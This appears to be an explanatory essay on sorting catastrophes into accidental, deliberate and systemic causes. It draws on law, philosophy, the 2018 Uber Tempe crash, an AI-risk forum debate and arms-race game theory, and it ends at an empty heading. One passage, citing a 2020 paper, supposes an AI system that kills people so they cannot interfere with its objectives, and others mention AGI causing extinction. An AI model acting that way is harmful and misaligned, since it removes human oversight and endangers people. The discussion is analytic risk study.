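# Accidental, deliberate and systemic causes of catastrophe, and how the class depends on the causal level examined

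## What are the three kinds of cause?

A catastrophe is an event or process that does very great harm, and a global catastrophe is one whose harm reaches a large part of humanity. People who study catastrophes often sort them by cause. Some are accidental, some are deliberate, and some are systemic, meaning that they result from a system of incentives and rules without anyone in particular choosing them. This sorting is useful because a faulty sensor, a terrorist group and an arms race need different remedies. But the class of a catastrophe often depends on how far back and at what scale one looks for its cause.

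Writers disagree about what counts as "very great". In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner set a threshold so high that it excluded earthquakes, volcanoes and natural pandemics, as Parson (2007) points out in a review, *The Big One*. The exact threshold does not matter for classifying causes, and the logic is easiest to see in a small example.

### The three classes

An accidental cause is a failure or error that causes harm nobody involved wanted. A deliberate cause is an act by someone who wanted the harm, either as an end in itself or as a means to something else. A systemic cause is a pattern of incentives, rules or connections that makes harm likely no matter who acts within it. Many writers use "structural" to mean much the same thing.

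Suppose a shop advertises twenty televisions at half price, first come, first served, and two hundred people turn up. When the doors open, a man near the front is looking at the televisions instead of his feet, and he catches his foot on the raised door sill. At the same moment, the woman behind him shoves him hard because she wants him on the floor and out of her way. He falls and breaks his wrist.

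The man's failure to look down is an accidental cause, since he might have kept his balance if he had looked. The woman's shove is a deliberate cause, even if she wanted him to fall but not to break his wrist. The offer is a systemic cause, because with so many people, so few televisions and a prize for speed, somebody was going to shove somebody. If this woman had stayed at home, another customer would probably have done it. The fall had all three causes, but a witness who saw only the man's feet will call it an accident, and one who was watching the woman will call it an assault.

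### Distance and scale

The causal chain of a harm is the sequence of events and conditions that leads to it. The proximate cause is the one nearest to the harm, and a distal cause lies further back. Causes in the same chain can belong to different classes. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. The collision was accidental, but one of its distal causes was deliberate, a terrorist attack on another airport. Planes were diverted because of the attack, and the airport where the collision happened became too congested to keep separate routes for taxiing and take-off.

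We need a test for which conditions belong in a causal chain, or the chain would include everything that ever happened. Ross and Kendler, in *Proximal and Distal Causes in Medicine*, favour the interventionist account, on which a factor is a cause if changing it would change the effect. Such a cause needs no physical contact with its effect, so it can be an absence, such as a deleted gene or a lack of money, or a decision made in a distant capital. By this test, the shop's offer is as much a cause as the shove.

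"Causal level", the usual phrase for where one looks for a cause, covers two separate things, distance and scale. Distance is how far back in the chain one looks. Scale is the size of the unit one examines, from a component or a person up to an organisation, a state or a system of states. The two often grow together. In the shop example, tracing the fall further back leads from one man's feet to another customer and then to an offer that moved a crowd. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of cause, uses the less artificial example of smoking. Tobacco smoke acts on cells and molecules, the exposure looks like a matter of individual habit, and political and economic conditions, such as the industry's access to poor markets, lie behind the habit.

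A cause's distance from an event is different from its scale. Suppose a builder set the shop's door sill a centimetre too high thirty years ago. That is a distant cause of the fall, but a small-scale one, because it was one man's work. The press of two hundred bodies is a large-scale cause, even though it acted at the moment of the fall.

Researchers in public health have argued about this at length, because they talk constantly of "proximal" (proximate) and "distal" causes of disease. Krieger (2008), in *Proximal, Distal, and the Politics of Causation*, objected that the two words run together measures of space, time, level and causal strength, and she wanted her colleagues to give them up. Ross and Kendler accept much of the complaint and keep the words. They do so by showing that large-scale social causes can stand in at least three positions relative to small biological ones:

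- A social cause can be distal. Access to clean water controls who meets the cholera germ, and the germ then causes the disease.
- It can run in parallel. A diet heavy in processed meat and certain gene variants both raise the risk of stomach cancer, and neither works through the other.
- It can be proximate. Parents' genes influence the home they make for a child, and the home influences how far the child gets in school. The studies in question looked at gene variants that the child had not inherited, so the genes could act only through the home.

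In the last case, the microscopic cause is distal and the social environment is proximal, which is the reverse of the usual order.

The stomach cancer example also shows that order in time differs from order in the causal chain. A person's genes are present decades before the processed meat, but they are not behind the meat in the chain because they do not act through it. "How far back" a cause is therefore means how many causal steps separate it from the outcome, however long those steps take. The same confusion occurs in discussions of "upstream" causes. *Framing action to reduce health inequalities* cites Lundberg, according to whom the image of the stream was originally about timing (helping people before they fall in), not the size of causes.

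Someone who asks for a deeper cause of a catastrophe may mean an earlier event or a bigger unit, and these can lead to different classes. An earlier event may well be one person's deliberate act. Looking at a bigger unit tends to reveal incentives and rules, which makes the systemic class more likely.

### Where the division comes from

The three classes do not seem to have a single inventor. Gundel (2005), in *Towards a New Typology of Crises*, thinks that the oldest and most common way of sorting disasters is probably the contrast between natural and man-made ones, and he thinks it a poor one. He sets four tests for a typology:

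- No crisis should belong to two classes.
- Every possible crisis should belong to some class.
- Crises in one class should call for similar measures of prevention and response.
- The number of classes should be manageable.

The old contrast covers every disaster, but its classes overlap. Global warming is a natural catastrophe in which the population is both victim and offender, and Gundel sees little sense in grouping it with a tsunami. More specific labels overlap too, since a bomb in a chemical plant is both terrorism and a chemical explosion. By the same tests, the accidental, deliberate and systemic classes are manageable in number but overlap badly, as the broken wrist example shows, and they cover every disaster only if natural ones have their own class.

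Other writers divide man-made catastrophes further. In a 2003 work that Gundel discusses, Mitroff and Alpaslan distinguished natural disasters, "normal" accidents, and "abnormal" accidents such as bombings and kidnappings. The phrase "normal accident" comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued in 1984 that breakdown is built into hazardous technologies whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. Mitroff and Alpaslan's classes do not quite match the three used here, because their "normal" class includes both accidental and systemic causes. The last step in Perrow's kind of accident is accidental, but the explanation is systemic. The subtitle of Martin Rees's *Our Final Hour*, also from 2003, comes closer to this scheme by listing terror, error and environmental disaster.

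Posner's 2004 book is arguably an early statement of the whole three-part division. Its chapter on the risks groups them into natural catastrophes, scientific accidents, other unintended man-made catastrophes, and intentional catastrophes. According to Parson, the examples Posner examined most closely under these headings were, respectively, an asteroid impact, a particle-accelerator experiment that sets off a chain reaction and reduces the Earth to a sphere of "strange matter" about 100 metres across, global climate change, and bioterrorism. The last three look very much like an accidental, a systemic and a deliberate catastrophe. The match is looser for climate change, because Posner's heading is a residual category defined by the absence of intention, whereas a systemic cause requires a pattern that produces the harm.

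By 2019, most authors writing about risks from artificial intelligence divided them into misuse, where a person uses a system to cause harm, and accidents, where the system behaves in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division as the prevailing approach and argued that it tends to consider only the last step of the causal chain. They added a structural perspective, which introduced the third class of cause to the debate about AI, though the broader idea is older.

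Their word "perspective" leaves open whether the three are separate categories or ways of looking at any risk. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post written with the researcher Jess Whittlestone, supports the second reading. On this view, every risk has incentives somewhere behind it, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of the risk is structural, but one can still ask how important the structural causes of a particular risk are. In a later comment, the post's author said more bluntly that things go wrong through malintent, incompetence or incentives, and often through a complicated mixture.

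The Global Burden of Disease study assigns a single proximal cause to each unit of lost health, a practice that goes back to the need to record one cause of death for each patient. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* objects that this makes the causes look independent, as if removing one would reduce the loss by exactly the amount attributed to it. A tally that put each catastrophe in only one class would invite the same mistake, because classing a third of them as accidents would not mean that perfect engineering could prevent a third.

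### The grid of 2020

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues divide human extinction risks more finely, sorting them by origin to learn how to stop each kind from starting. They set natural risks apart and place the rest in a grid, according to how many people it takes to trigger the harm and whether those people fail to foresee it, foresee it without intending it, or intend it. The grid doesn't use the three classes, so the last column of the table gives only the nearest match.

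| Risk | People needed | The harm is | Example | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen | few | unforeseen | a new technology with a danger its makers do not know of | accidental, loosely |
| Accident | few | foreseen, not intended | an engineered pathogen escapes from an experiment despite precautions | accidental |
| Malicious | few | intended | terrorists release an engineered virus | deliberate |
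| Latent | many | unforeseen | the widespread use of asbestos before anyone knew it caused disease | accidental or systemic |
| Commons | many | foreseen, not intended | countries fail to act together on global warming | systemic |
| Conflict | many | intended | war, genocide | deliberate and systemic |

The boundaries between the cells are not sharp, as the paper acknowledges. "Few" gradually becomes "many" somewhere around a hundred thousand or a million people, although most plausible risks seem to require either far fewer (a company, a military unit) or far more (the population of a major power). Knowledge and intention are strictly two dimensions, but the paper treats them as one scale because a person can hardly intend a harm without being aware that it might happen.

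Malicious risks fit the deliberate class well, since both require only an intent to cause harm, not an intent to cause extinction. In a commons risk, many people know about the damage but carry on because nobody can stop it alone, which makes it one of the clearest examples of a systemic cause.

In the grid, "accident" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary speech, because somebody must have foreseen the possibility. Harm that the people involved did not foresee is an unseen risk. Both belong in the accidental class, since nobody wanted the result, but an unseen risk fits less well because nothing has to fail. A physics experiment could run exactly to plan and still do something terrible that nobody had thought of. In the paper's own example, an AI system learns unexpectedly fast and deliberately kills people so that they cannot interfere with its objectives. That is an unseen risk because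 only the humans' knowledge counts in the grid.

Latent risks fit badly for another reason. Nobody wanted asbestos to make people ill, which suggests an accident. But the material was in use everywhere, so replacing one builder with another would have changed nothing, which suggests a systemic cause. A latent risk differs from a commons risk only in that people don't yet know about the danger, so it can change class as they learn. People burned fossil fuels on a large scale for many decades before they realised that this contributed to climate change. As understanding grows, the same emissions move from the latent cell towards the commons cell. The paper notes that this boundary is blurred, and suggests that climate change could still be a latent risk today if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

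Even natural risks fall partly within these three classes. Asteroid impacts don't result from human error or intent, but people can look for asteroids and may learn to deflect them, so a full explanation of an impact would have to include why prevention failed. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that when the world spends too little on preventing a risk, the shortfall is likely to be a commons problem. By that reasoning, almost any catastrophe would have a systemic cause at the level of governments, because each left prevention to the others.

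Conflict is the hardest risk to place in one of the three classes. In a war people kill each other on purpose, so the cause is deliberate. But according to the paper, the harm in most conflicts is only a means to some other goal, and the sides fail to reach settlements that would leave them all better off. The same kind of failure makes commons risks systemic. The paper also classifies nuclear war in more than one way. It lists a war that begins with a faulty early-warning system under accidents, and one that grows out of a conventional proxy war under conflict, although the same weapons do the damage in both.

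## Why is the line between accident and deliberate act unclear?

Suppose an early-warning system gives a false alarm of an attack, and an officer launches missiles in response. Most people would call the resulting war accidental, even though the officer launched the missiles on purpose and knew that millions would die. "Deliberate" can mean at least three things: that a person chose to act, that he foresaw the harm, or that he wanted it. In many disasters only some of these are true, because people usually choose what they do, often know that it is risky, and rarely want the result.

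The definitions in the previous section depend on the third question, since a cause is deliberate only if someone wanted the harm as an end or a means. They do not clearly cover a foreseen side effect, which is a result that the actor expected but did not want. For example, a factory owner may tip waste into a river to save money, knowing that it will poison people downstream. The owner does not want to poison anyone, but the poisoning is hardly an accident, because nothing failed and nobody made an error.

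### Degrees of intention in law

Criminal lawyers use a finer scale. Section 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code, a 1962 template for state legislatures, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. The table applies them to an imaginary outbreak of a lethal virus and adds blameless accident at the bottom.

| Step | State of mind about the harm | How the outbreak starts |
|---|---|---|
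| Purpose | The person's aim is to cause it | A cult releases the virus to kill people |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain that it will follow | An army releases the virus to kill the enemy's cattle, knowing that it will spread to people |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A laboratory head knows that an air filter is failing and carries on, to publish before a rival |
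| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk but was not | The laboratory head never thinks to have the filters checked |
| Blameless accident | No culpable lapse | A properly tested filter fails because of a flaw that no test could have revealed |

Recklessness and negligence both require a gross departure from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved. Foreseeing a risk is therefore not enough to make someone reckless. A surgeon may know that an operation could kill the patient and still be right to operate.

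English law draws the line around intention differently. In *Woollin* (1998), the House of Lords held that a jury may find that a defendant intended death or serious injury if it was a virtually certain result of his act and he realised this, which lawyers call oblique intent. The usual example is a man who bombs a plane to claim the insurance on its cargo. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows they won't. Under the American code he kills them knowingly, while an English jury may find that he intended to kill them. He can be guilty of murder in both systems, so the difference is mostly in wording.

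The boundary between knowledge and recklessness depends on how probable the harm is, which depends on how many activities are considered and for how long. The head of a laboratory with a 1 per cent chance of a leak each year is taking a risk, and may be reckless. But if a regulator licenses a hundred such laboratories for five years, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is over 99 per cent. The regulator can be practically certain of a leak without knowing where it will happen. A resulting outbreak can therefore be both a risk that the laboratory's head took and a foreseen side effect of the regulator's licensing.

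### One act under several descriptions

The line is also unclear because the same act can be both intentional and unintentional, depending on how it is described. In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe argued that an act is intentional or unintentional only under a description. She gave the example of a man pumping poisoned water into the cistern of a house. Someone else has poisoned the water, and the man's movements can be described as moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern or poisoning the people inside the house. If he knows nothing about the poison, he fills the cistern intentionally but poisons the household unintentionally.

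Donald Davidson also makes this point in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963). He describes a man who comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without his knowing it, alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with four descriptions, and the man does not intentionally alert the prowler. Davidson later argued that an event is somebody's action only if it is intentional under at least one description. If he was right, every accident that consists of a human action involves something that somebody did on purpose. For example, someone who spills coffee because he thinks it is tea still meant to spill what was in the cup.

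An officer who fires nuclear missiles because of a false alarm intends to fire them and to retaliate against what he believes is an attack. He does not intend to start a nuclear war, because he thinks one has already started. Whether the launch was deliberate therefore depends on which of these descriptions we use.

Anscombe also considered a pumper who knows about the poison but doesn't care, because he only wants his wages. By her criteria he does not poison the household intentionally, although he is hardly innocent. Most people seem to disagree with her about cases like this.

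### Knobe's experiment

In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe asked 78 people in a Manhattan park to read a short story about the chairman of a company. Half of them read a version in which a vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The other half read a version in which the programme helps the environment and the chairman is equally indifferent.

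Of those who read about the harm, 82 per cent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 per cent of those who read about the benefit said he helped it intentionally. His foresight and indifference were the same in both stories, so the difference must come from how people regard the side effect. Knobe found a similar gap with another 42 people and a story about a lieutenant who sends soldiers up a hill without caring whether this puts them in danger or takes them out of it. Participants in both experiments also thought the agents deserved much blame for the harm and very little praise for the benefit.

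*Many Labs 2*, a 2018 project in which Klein and colleagues repeated 28 psychology studies in samples from many countries, replicated the result, with an effect at least as large as in the original. The explanation is more controversial. Adams and Steadman suggested in 2004 that people say "intentionally" to convey blame, since denying that the act was intentional would sound like an excuse. Machery (2008) argued that the effect does not need a moral judgement. In his story, a man orders the largest smoothie in the shop and learns that it now costs a dollar more, which he doesn't mind. Nearly everyone said that he paid the extra dollar intentionally. When the drink came with a free commemorative cup instead, fewer than half said that he got the cup intentionally. Machery proposed that people see a cost as something one accepts in order to reach a goal, and so as part of what one does on purpose.

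On any of these explanations, a label applied after a disaster reflects more than what someone was thinking beforehand. People are likely to judge that an indifferent executive acted more deliberately if the company's product poisons a town than if it cleans the town's water, even if the executive knew equally well what would happen in each case. A survey that asked people which past catastrophes were deliberate would partly measure how bad they thought the results were.

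This carries over to real disasters only to a limited extent. Knobe's chairman is told that the harm is certain to follow, whereas after most real disasters people argue about who knew what and how likely the harm seemed. The death of a pedestrian in Arizona shows how complicated this becomes, even with cameras running.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, a law journal article, calls hers the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents but does not assign fault.

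The car was a Volvo with Uber's sensors and software added, and one operator sat behind the wheel. It was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for Herzberg | Software's prediction or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | unknown object | standing still |
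| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still, then driving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and unknown object | switches between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still, then riding along the next lane |
| 1.5 | unknown object | partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | fully in the car's path; emergency, but no braking for one second |
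| 0.2 | bicycle | sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The sensors worked, and the software tracked Herzberg until the crash. But whenever it changed her label, it discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object, so it repeatedly failed to detect that she was walking steadily across the road.

Two separate sets of braking functions could have helped, but Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. When Volvo simulated the crash with its system on and ideal sensors, the car missed the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

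Uber had also restricted its own system's braking. If avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because false alarms might otherwise cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. After that second, the car would brake hard only if braking within Uber's limits could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

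So Uber relied on the operator, and its rules required her to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and intervene in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. An attentive operator would not have needed to, but it is less clear that anyone could have stayed attentive. Research that the NTSB reviewed found that people are very poor at monitoring automated systems, and get worse as the system fails less often. The operator had already driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode.

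### Popular accounts of the crash

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* gives a simpler version of the story, the one best known among people who write about AI risk. In it, engineers disabled an emergency brake because they worried that it would make the car overly cautious and look worse than competitors' vehicles. The NTSB's report mentions no concern about competitors. This version also seems to treat the two braking systems as one. Uber limited its own system because of worry about false alarms, but turned off Volvo's because of radar interference and conflicting commands.

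Part of the confusion comes from the NTSB's preliminary report. Citing that report, Fortune (2018) said that Uber disabled Volvo's braking to reduce the potential for "erratic behavior". The Los Angeles Times (2018) gave the same reason for the lack of emergency braking under computer control, and added that the system was not designed to alert the driver. The final report is more exact about the alert, which did not sound when the emergency began but did sound a fifth of a second before impact.

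Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that employees alleged the braking features were off partly because managers wanted to impress the new chief executive with a ride. The NTSB neither confirmed nor ruled this out, so it remains an allegation. The same decision could have had both an engineering reason and this motive.

The software did not assign the goal of crossing to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their movement if it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB's statement, quoted in Fortune (2019), that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" is therefore slightly too strong. However, the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

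### Was it an accident?

Nobody wanted Herzberg to die, so under the definitions used here the crash had no deliberate cause. The other two questions are harder. Uber chose to run the car without Volvo's braking and to replace the two people in each car with one, which let it put more cars on the road. It also foresaw some of the danger, since its training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for jaywalkers, a hazard its software handled badly. In the 11 months to February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Yet supervisors rarely looked at footage from the cameras pointed at the operators.

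The NTSB found that Uber "did not adequately recognize" the risk that operators would become complacent, which sounds like negligence. It also found that Uber did not adequately manage the anticipated risk from the software's limitations, which sounds closer to recklessness, though the agency used neither word. Whether the risk was justified depends partly on how hard it was to avoid. Uber later overcame the obstacles to keeping Volvo's braking on during tests by changing its radar frequencies and working out with Volvo which system's brake commands should have priority.

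The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, chose to watch the show but did not intend to miss seeing Herzberg. She was charged with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury. Recklessness is a step closer to intent than negligence, but endangerment is the lesser offence because it does not require a death.

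The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor safety culture, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. Its vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, agreed with the report but added a statement that the event "was not an accident", because accidents are unforeseeable and this sequence of events was predictable except for the exact time and place. The report's cover reads "Highway Accident Report", so he and his colleagues used "accident" in two senses while accepting the same facts.

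### Krueger's objection to "accident"

The same argument has arisen among people who study AI risk, about catastrophes that have not happened. In January 2023 the AI researcher David Krueger attacked the usual division into accident and misuse in a forum post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster.) He expected companies to deploy AI recklessly or negligently unless governments regulated them. He argued that calling the result an accident would make it sound unpredictable and excuse people who should have known better, and in some cases did. He thought "misuse" was also wrong because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but he feared that many people would accept some risk to everyone in exchange for a large benefit to themselves.

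Several readers thought that he had misunderstood the word "accident". John Wentworth associated it with a painfully obvious risk that nobody had mitigated, and thought engineers used it that way for industrial accidents. Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural" was the word that suggested no particular person or company had done wrong. Steven Byrnes gave the example of a driver who shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and accidentally drives through the front door of a shop. Nobody would take "accidentally" to mean that the driver could not have foreseen the crash.

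Rob Bensinger thought "accident" was a poor term because it sounds minor. He was also wary of replacing it with "recklessness". Researchers who don't feel reckless might conclude that the warning didn't apply to them, and the discussion would shift from the properties of the AI to the psychology of its developers.

An artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, might kill everyone whether or not the people who switched it on wanted that. Byrnes also wanted to keep the distinction because, in his experience, newcomers assume that any warning about extinction concerns people who want it, however often he says otherwise, and a word for the unwanted case helps to correct them. The two cases also call for different work, since better engineering can help a developer who wants a safe system but does little to stop one who wants a massacre.

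Krueger replied to Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", and he asked Bensinger whether "intended" meant that the developers sought an outcome or only that they could predict it. The legal scale classes the first as purpose and the second as knowledge. Krueger later clarified that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes largely agreed. Byrnes considered a war in which two countries use AGIs and humanity dies in the crossfire. The systems did what their designers wanted, but he did not think that either side had necessarily misused its system.

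Much of this dispute is therefore about words. Seb Farquhar, another commenter, noted that Wentworth and Krueger could both be right, because the negligent but unintended harm Krueger described falls between the usual senses of "accident" and "misuse". Usage also varies by field. According to other commenters, people in road safety are abandoning "accident" because it seems to excuse the driver, while people in aviation still use it for any unplanned loss. Someone who says "reckless" or "negligent" where those words apply can keep Byrnes's distinction without implying that nobody was at fault. Knobe's result gives Krueger only limited support, because it suggests that people who blame someone are more willing to call the harm intentional, but not that calling it an accident makes them blame anyone less.

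Byrnes proposed a good test of whether the dispute was only about the connotations of "accident". He asked Krueger to replace the word everywhere with a phrase meaning an incident that the people who pressed "run" on the AGI code did not specifically intend. Krueger was still unhappy, partly because the phrase assumes that there is such a thing as "the AGI code" and so leaves out catastrophes that do not come from one identifiable program.

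They also disagreed about what would reduce the danger. Krueger told Shah that the word "accident" leads people to ask developers to be more careful, even though incentives will keep pushing developers to be less careful. Byrnes wanted a technical manual that would let a single team build an AGI without causing a catastrophe that nobody wanted. Krueger thought this goal was extremely ambitious, and argued that countries could instead agree not to build dangerous systems at all. He expected it to be easier to agree never to build AGI than to agree to wait until it was safe. Byrnes thought it might be possible to delay AGI for a while, but not forever.

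## When is the cause systemic?

Krueger doubted that telling developers to be careful would do much while incentives pushed them the other way. Four years earlier, Zwetsloot and Dafoe had raised the same worry more generally, that people who look only at the last step of the causal chain think of remedies that act on that step, such as ethical guidelines for engineers or punishing the culprit to deter others.

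When people call a harm misuse or an accident, they assume that a change in one agent would have made it much less likely. The culprit might have had better motives or no access to the technology, or the engineer might have been more patient or competent. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume instead that in many situations the risk would stay about the same if any one agent behaved differently. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

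### Fifty skiers

Suppose fifty skiers cross a slope in a season, and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of starting an avalanche that buries the village below. The chance that none does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or 36.4 per cent, so the village has a 63.6 per cent chance of being buried.

| Change made before the season | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| None | 63.6% |
| One skier stays at home | 62.8% |
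| Twenty-five skiers stay at home | 39.7% |
| Barriers on the slope halve every skier's chance of starting an avalanche | 39.5% |

After the disaster, an investigator will probably find the skier who started it, and may fairly call her careless. But keeping her at home would have lowered the risk by less than one percentage point. The barriers lower the risk about as much as sending half the skiers home.

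A cause can be more or less systemic by this test. Suppose instead that one wild skier has a 40 per cent chance of starting an avalanche, and the other forty-nine have a 1 per cent chance each. The total risk is 63.3 per cent, almost the same as before, but it falls to 38.9 per cent if the wild skier stays at home, so both he and the slope matter.

A cause is systemic only if it raises the probability of catastrophe from many possible triggers at once. Having many triggers is not enough. Fifty unrelated faults in fifty unrelated machines could produce the same numbers as the fifty skiers, and fixing one fault would hardly help. But those faults have no common cause that anyone could change the way barriers change the slope.

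The calculation also assumes that the skiers ignore each other, but real agents often respond to each other. In the shop with the cheap televisions, another customer would have taken the place of the woman who shoved, so keeping her away would not have reduced the risk. Changing one agent can also do more good than the table shows, for example if one cautious company persuades its rivals to be cautious.

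### The railways of 1914

Zwetsloot and Dafoe's historical example is the outbreak of the First World War. According to one well-known interpretation, the railway schedules of Europe's armies interlocked so closely that a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Nobody misused the railways and the trains ran as intended, but the schedules pushed governments with largely defensive aims into a general war. Derrick's *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914* quotes the strongest version of this view, from the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who wrote that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables".

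Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that scholars still argue about the role railways played. In *The Great Train Race*, Mitchell (1992) takes the milder view that railways did not lead directly to war but did speed up competition between the powers.

Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2017), in *New Light on 1914?*, debate how far military schedules overwhelmed the politicians. Marc Trachtenberg largely agrees that Russia's general mobilisation cut off negotiations that would normally have produced an agreement. At 3 a.m. on 30 July, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, demanded that Austria accept a negotiated solution. The next day the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, was ready to press France and Russia to accept any reasonable German proposal, but by then it was too late.

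However, Trachtenberg warns against taking this argument too far. Bethmann changed course only after he learned, on 29 July, that Russia had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria. Until then the Germans had thought the Russians were bluffing. The threat of war had therefore started the negotiations that the general mobilisation later ended. Trachtenberg adds that the story about military schedules has always been attractive because it clears the political leaders of blame.

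Dale Copeland, who replies to Trachtenberg in the same forum, puts much more weight on Germany. He argues that it preferred a continental war while it could still beat Russia, whereas France and Russia would have preferred the status quo or a negotiated settlement. If he is right, a change in German policy alone would probably have prevented war that summer, and the exact order of the mobilisations matters little. Individuals may have mattered as well. Trachtenberg cites the Russian general Dobrorolsky, who wrote in 1923 that war could have been avoided at the time if different men had been running Russia's military.

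Historians disagree about how likely the First World War was. The moderator of a roundtable on the Cambridge Blog remarked that some had recently called the war improbable and stressed how stable the international system was. In a chapter of *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies* (Goertz and Levy, 2005), Paul Schroeder treats the war as unavoidable. The railways show how a technology could help to cause a war while working exactly as intended, but it is much less certain that they did so in 1914.

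### Incentives and the arms race

Systemic causes work in at least two ways. In one, incentives lead competent people to take risks they would rather avoid. The usual model is a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In this version, two states each decide whether to build a new weapon, and the numbers rank the outcomes for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | State B restrains itself | State B builds |
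|---|---|---|
| **State A restrains itself** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **State A builds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 2 by building and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had built. Neither government has made a mistake, and neither wanted this result.

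The result of the one-agent test here depends on whether A's leader is replaced or A holds back. Replacing the leader with someone equally competent and equally concerned about the country's security would make little difference, because the new leader would face the same payoff table. If A held back, the outcome would change a great deal, because the race would end and A would be at B's mercy. This distinction matters less in a race among fifty companies, because the other forty-nine would carry on even if one stopped.

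A small change in the payoffs changes the diagnosis. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said that his country would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. A state that means this prefers mutual restraint to being the only one with the weapon, so the 3s and 4s in the table change places. Each state then does best by matching what the other does, so mutual restraint can last as long as they trust each other, but mistrust alone can start a race. Reliable inspections might be enough to prevent it, whereas in the original game the states also need a way to make building unprofitable.

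Historians of 1914 are divided over a similar question. Copeland criticizes Trachtenberg for not considering how each state ranked the possible outcomes. If Germany preferred a continental war to any settlement on offer, as Copeland believes, it was not trapped in either of these games.

A systemic cause can have a deliberate act behind it. Robert Jervis, who introduces the 1914 forum, says that when he teaches the prisoner's dilemma, a student occasionally asks who put the people in this situation. He thinks this is a good question because one actor's moves can change the situation that others face later.

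*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) applies the same reasoning to companies and states that develop AI. In its model, they all accelerate, although coordinated restraint would be better for all of them, including the likely winners. Acceleration by everyone is the model's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome in which no developer can do better by changing course alone. The result is stronger if developers take catastrophic risks into account than if they discount them.

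*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race in pairs, and finds that falling behind drove players to make unsafe choices. This suggests that competitive pressure affects real people as well as the rational players of a model, though the participants did not risk losing customers or being penalised by a regulator.

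Outside the laboratory, companies have incentives both for and against caution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors, and that many of the harms fall on third parties rather than on the company. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and the benefits of reliable systems can push companies towards caution. A claim that a particular market resembles the prisoner's dilemma therefore needs evidence from that market.

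### Normal accidents

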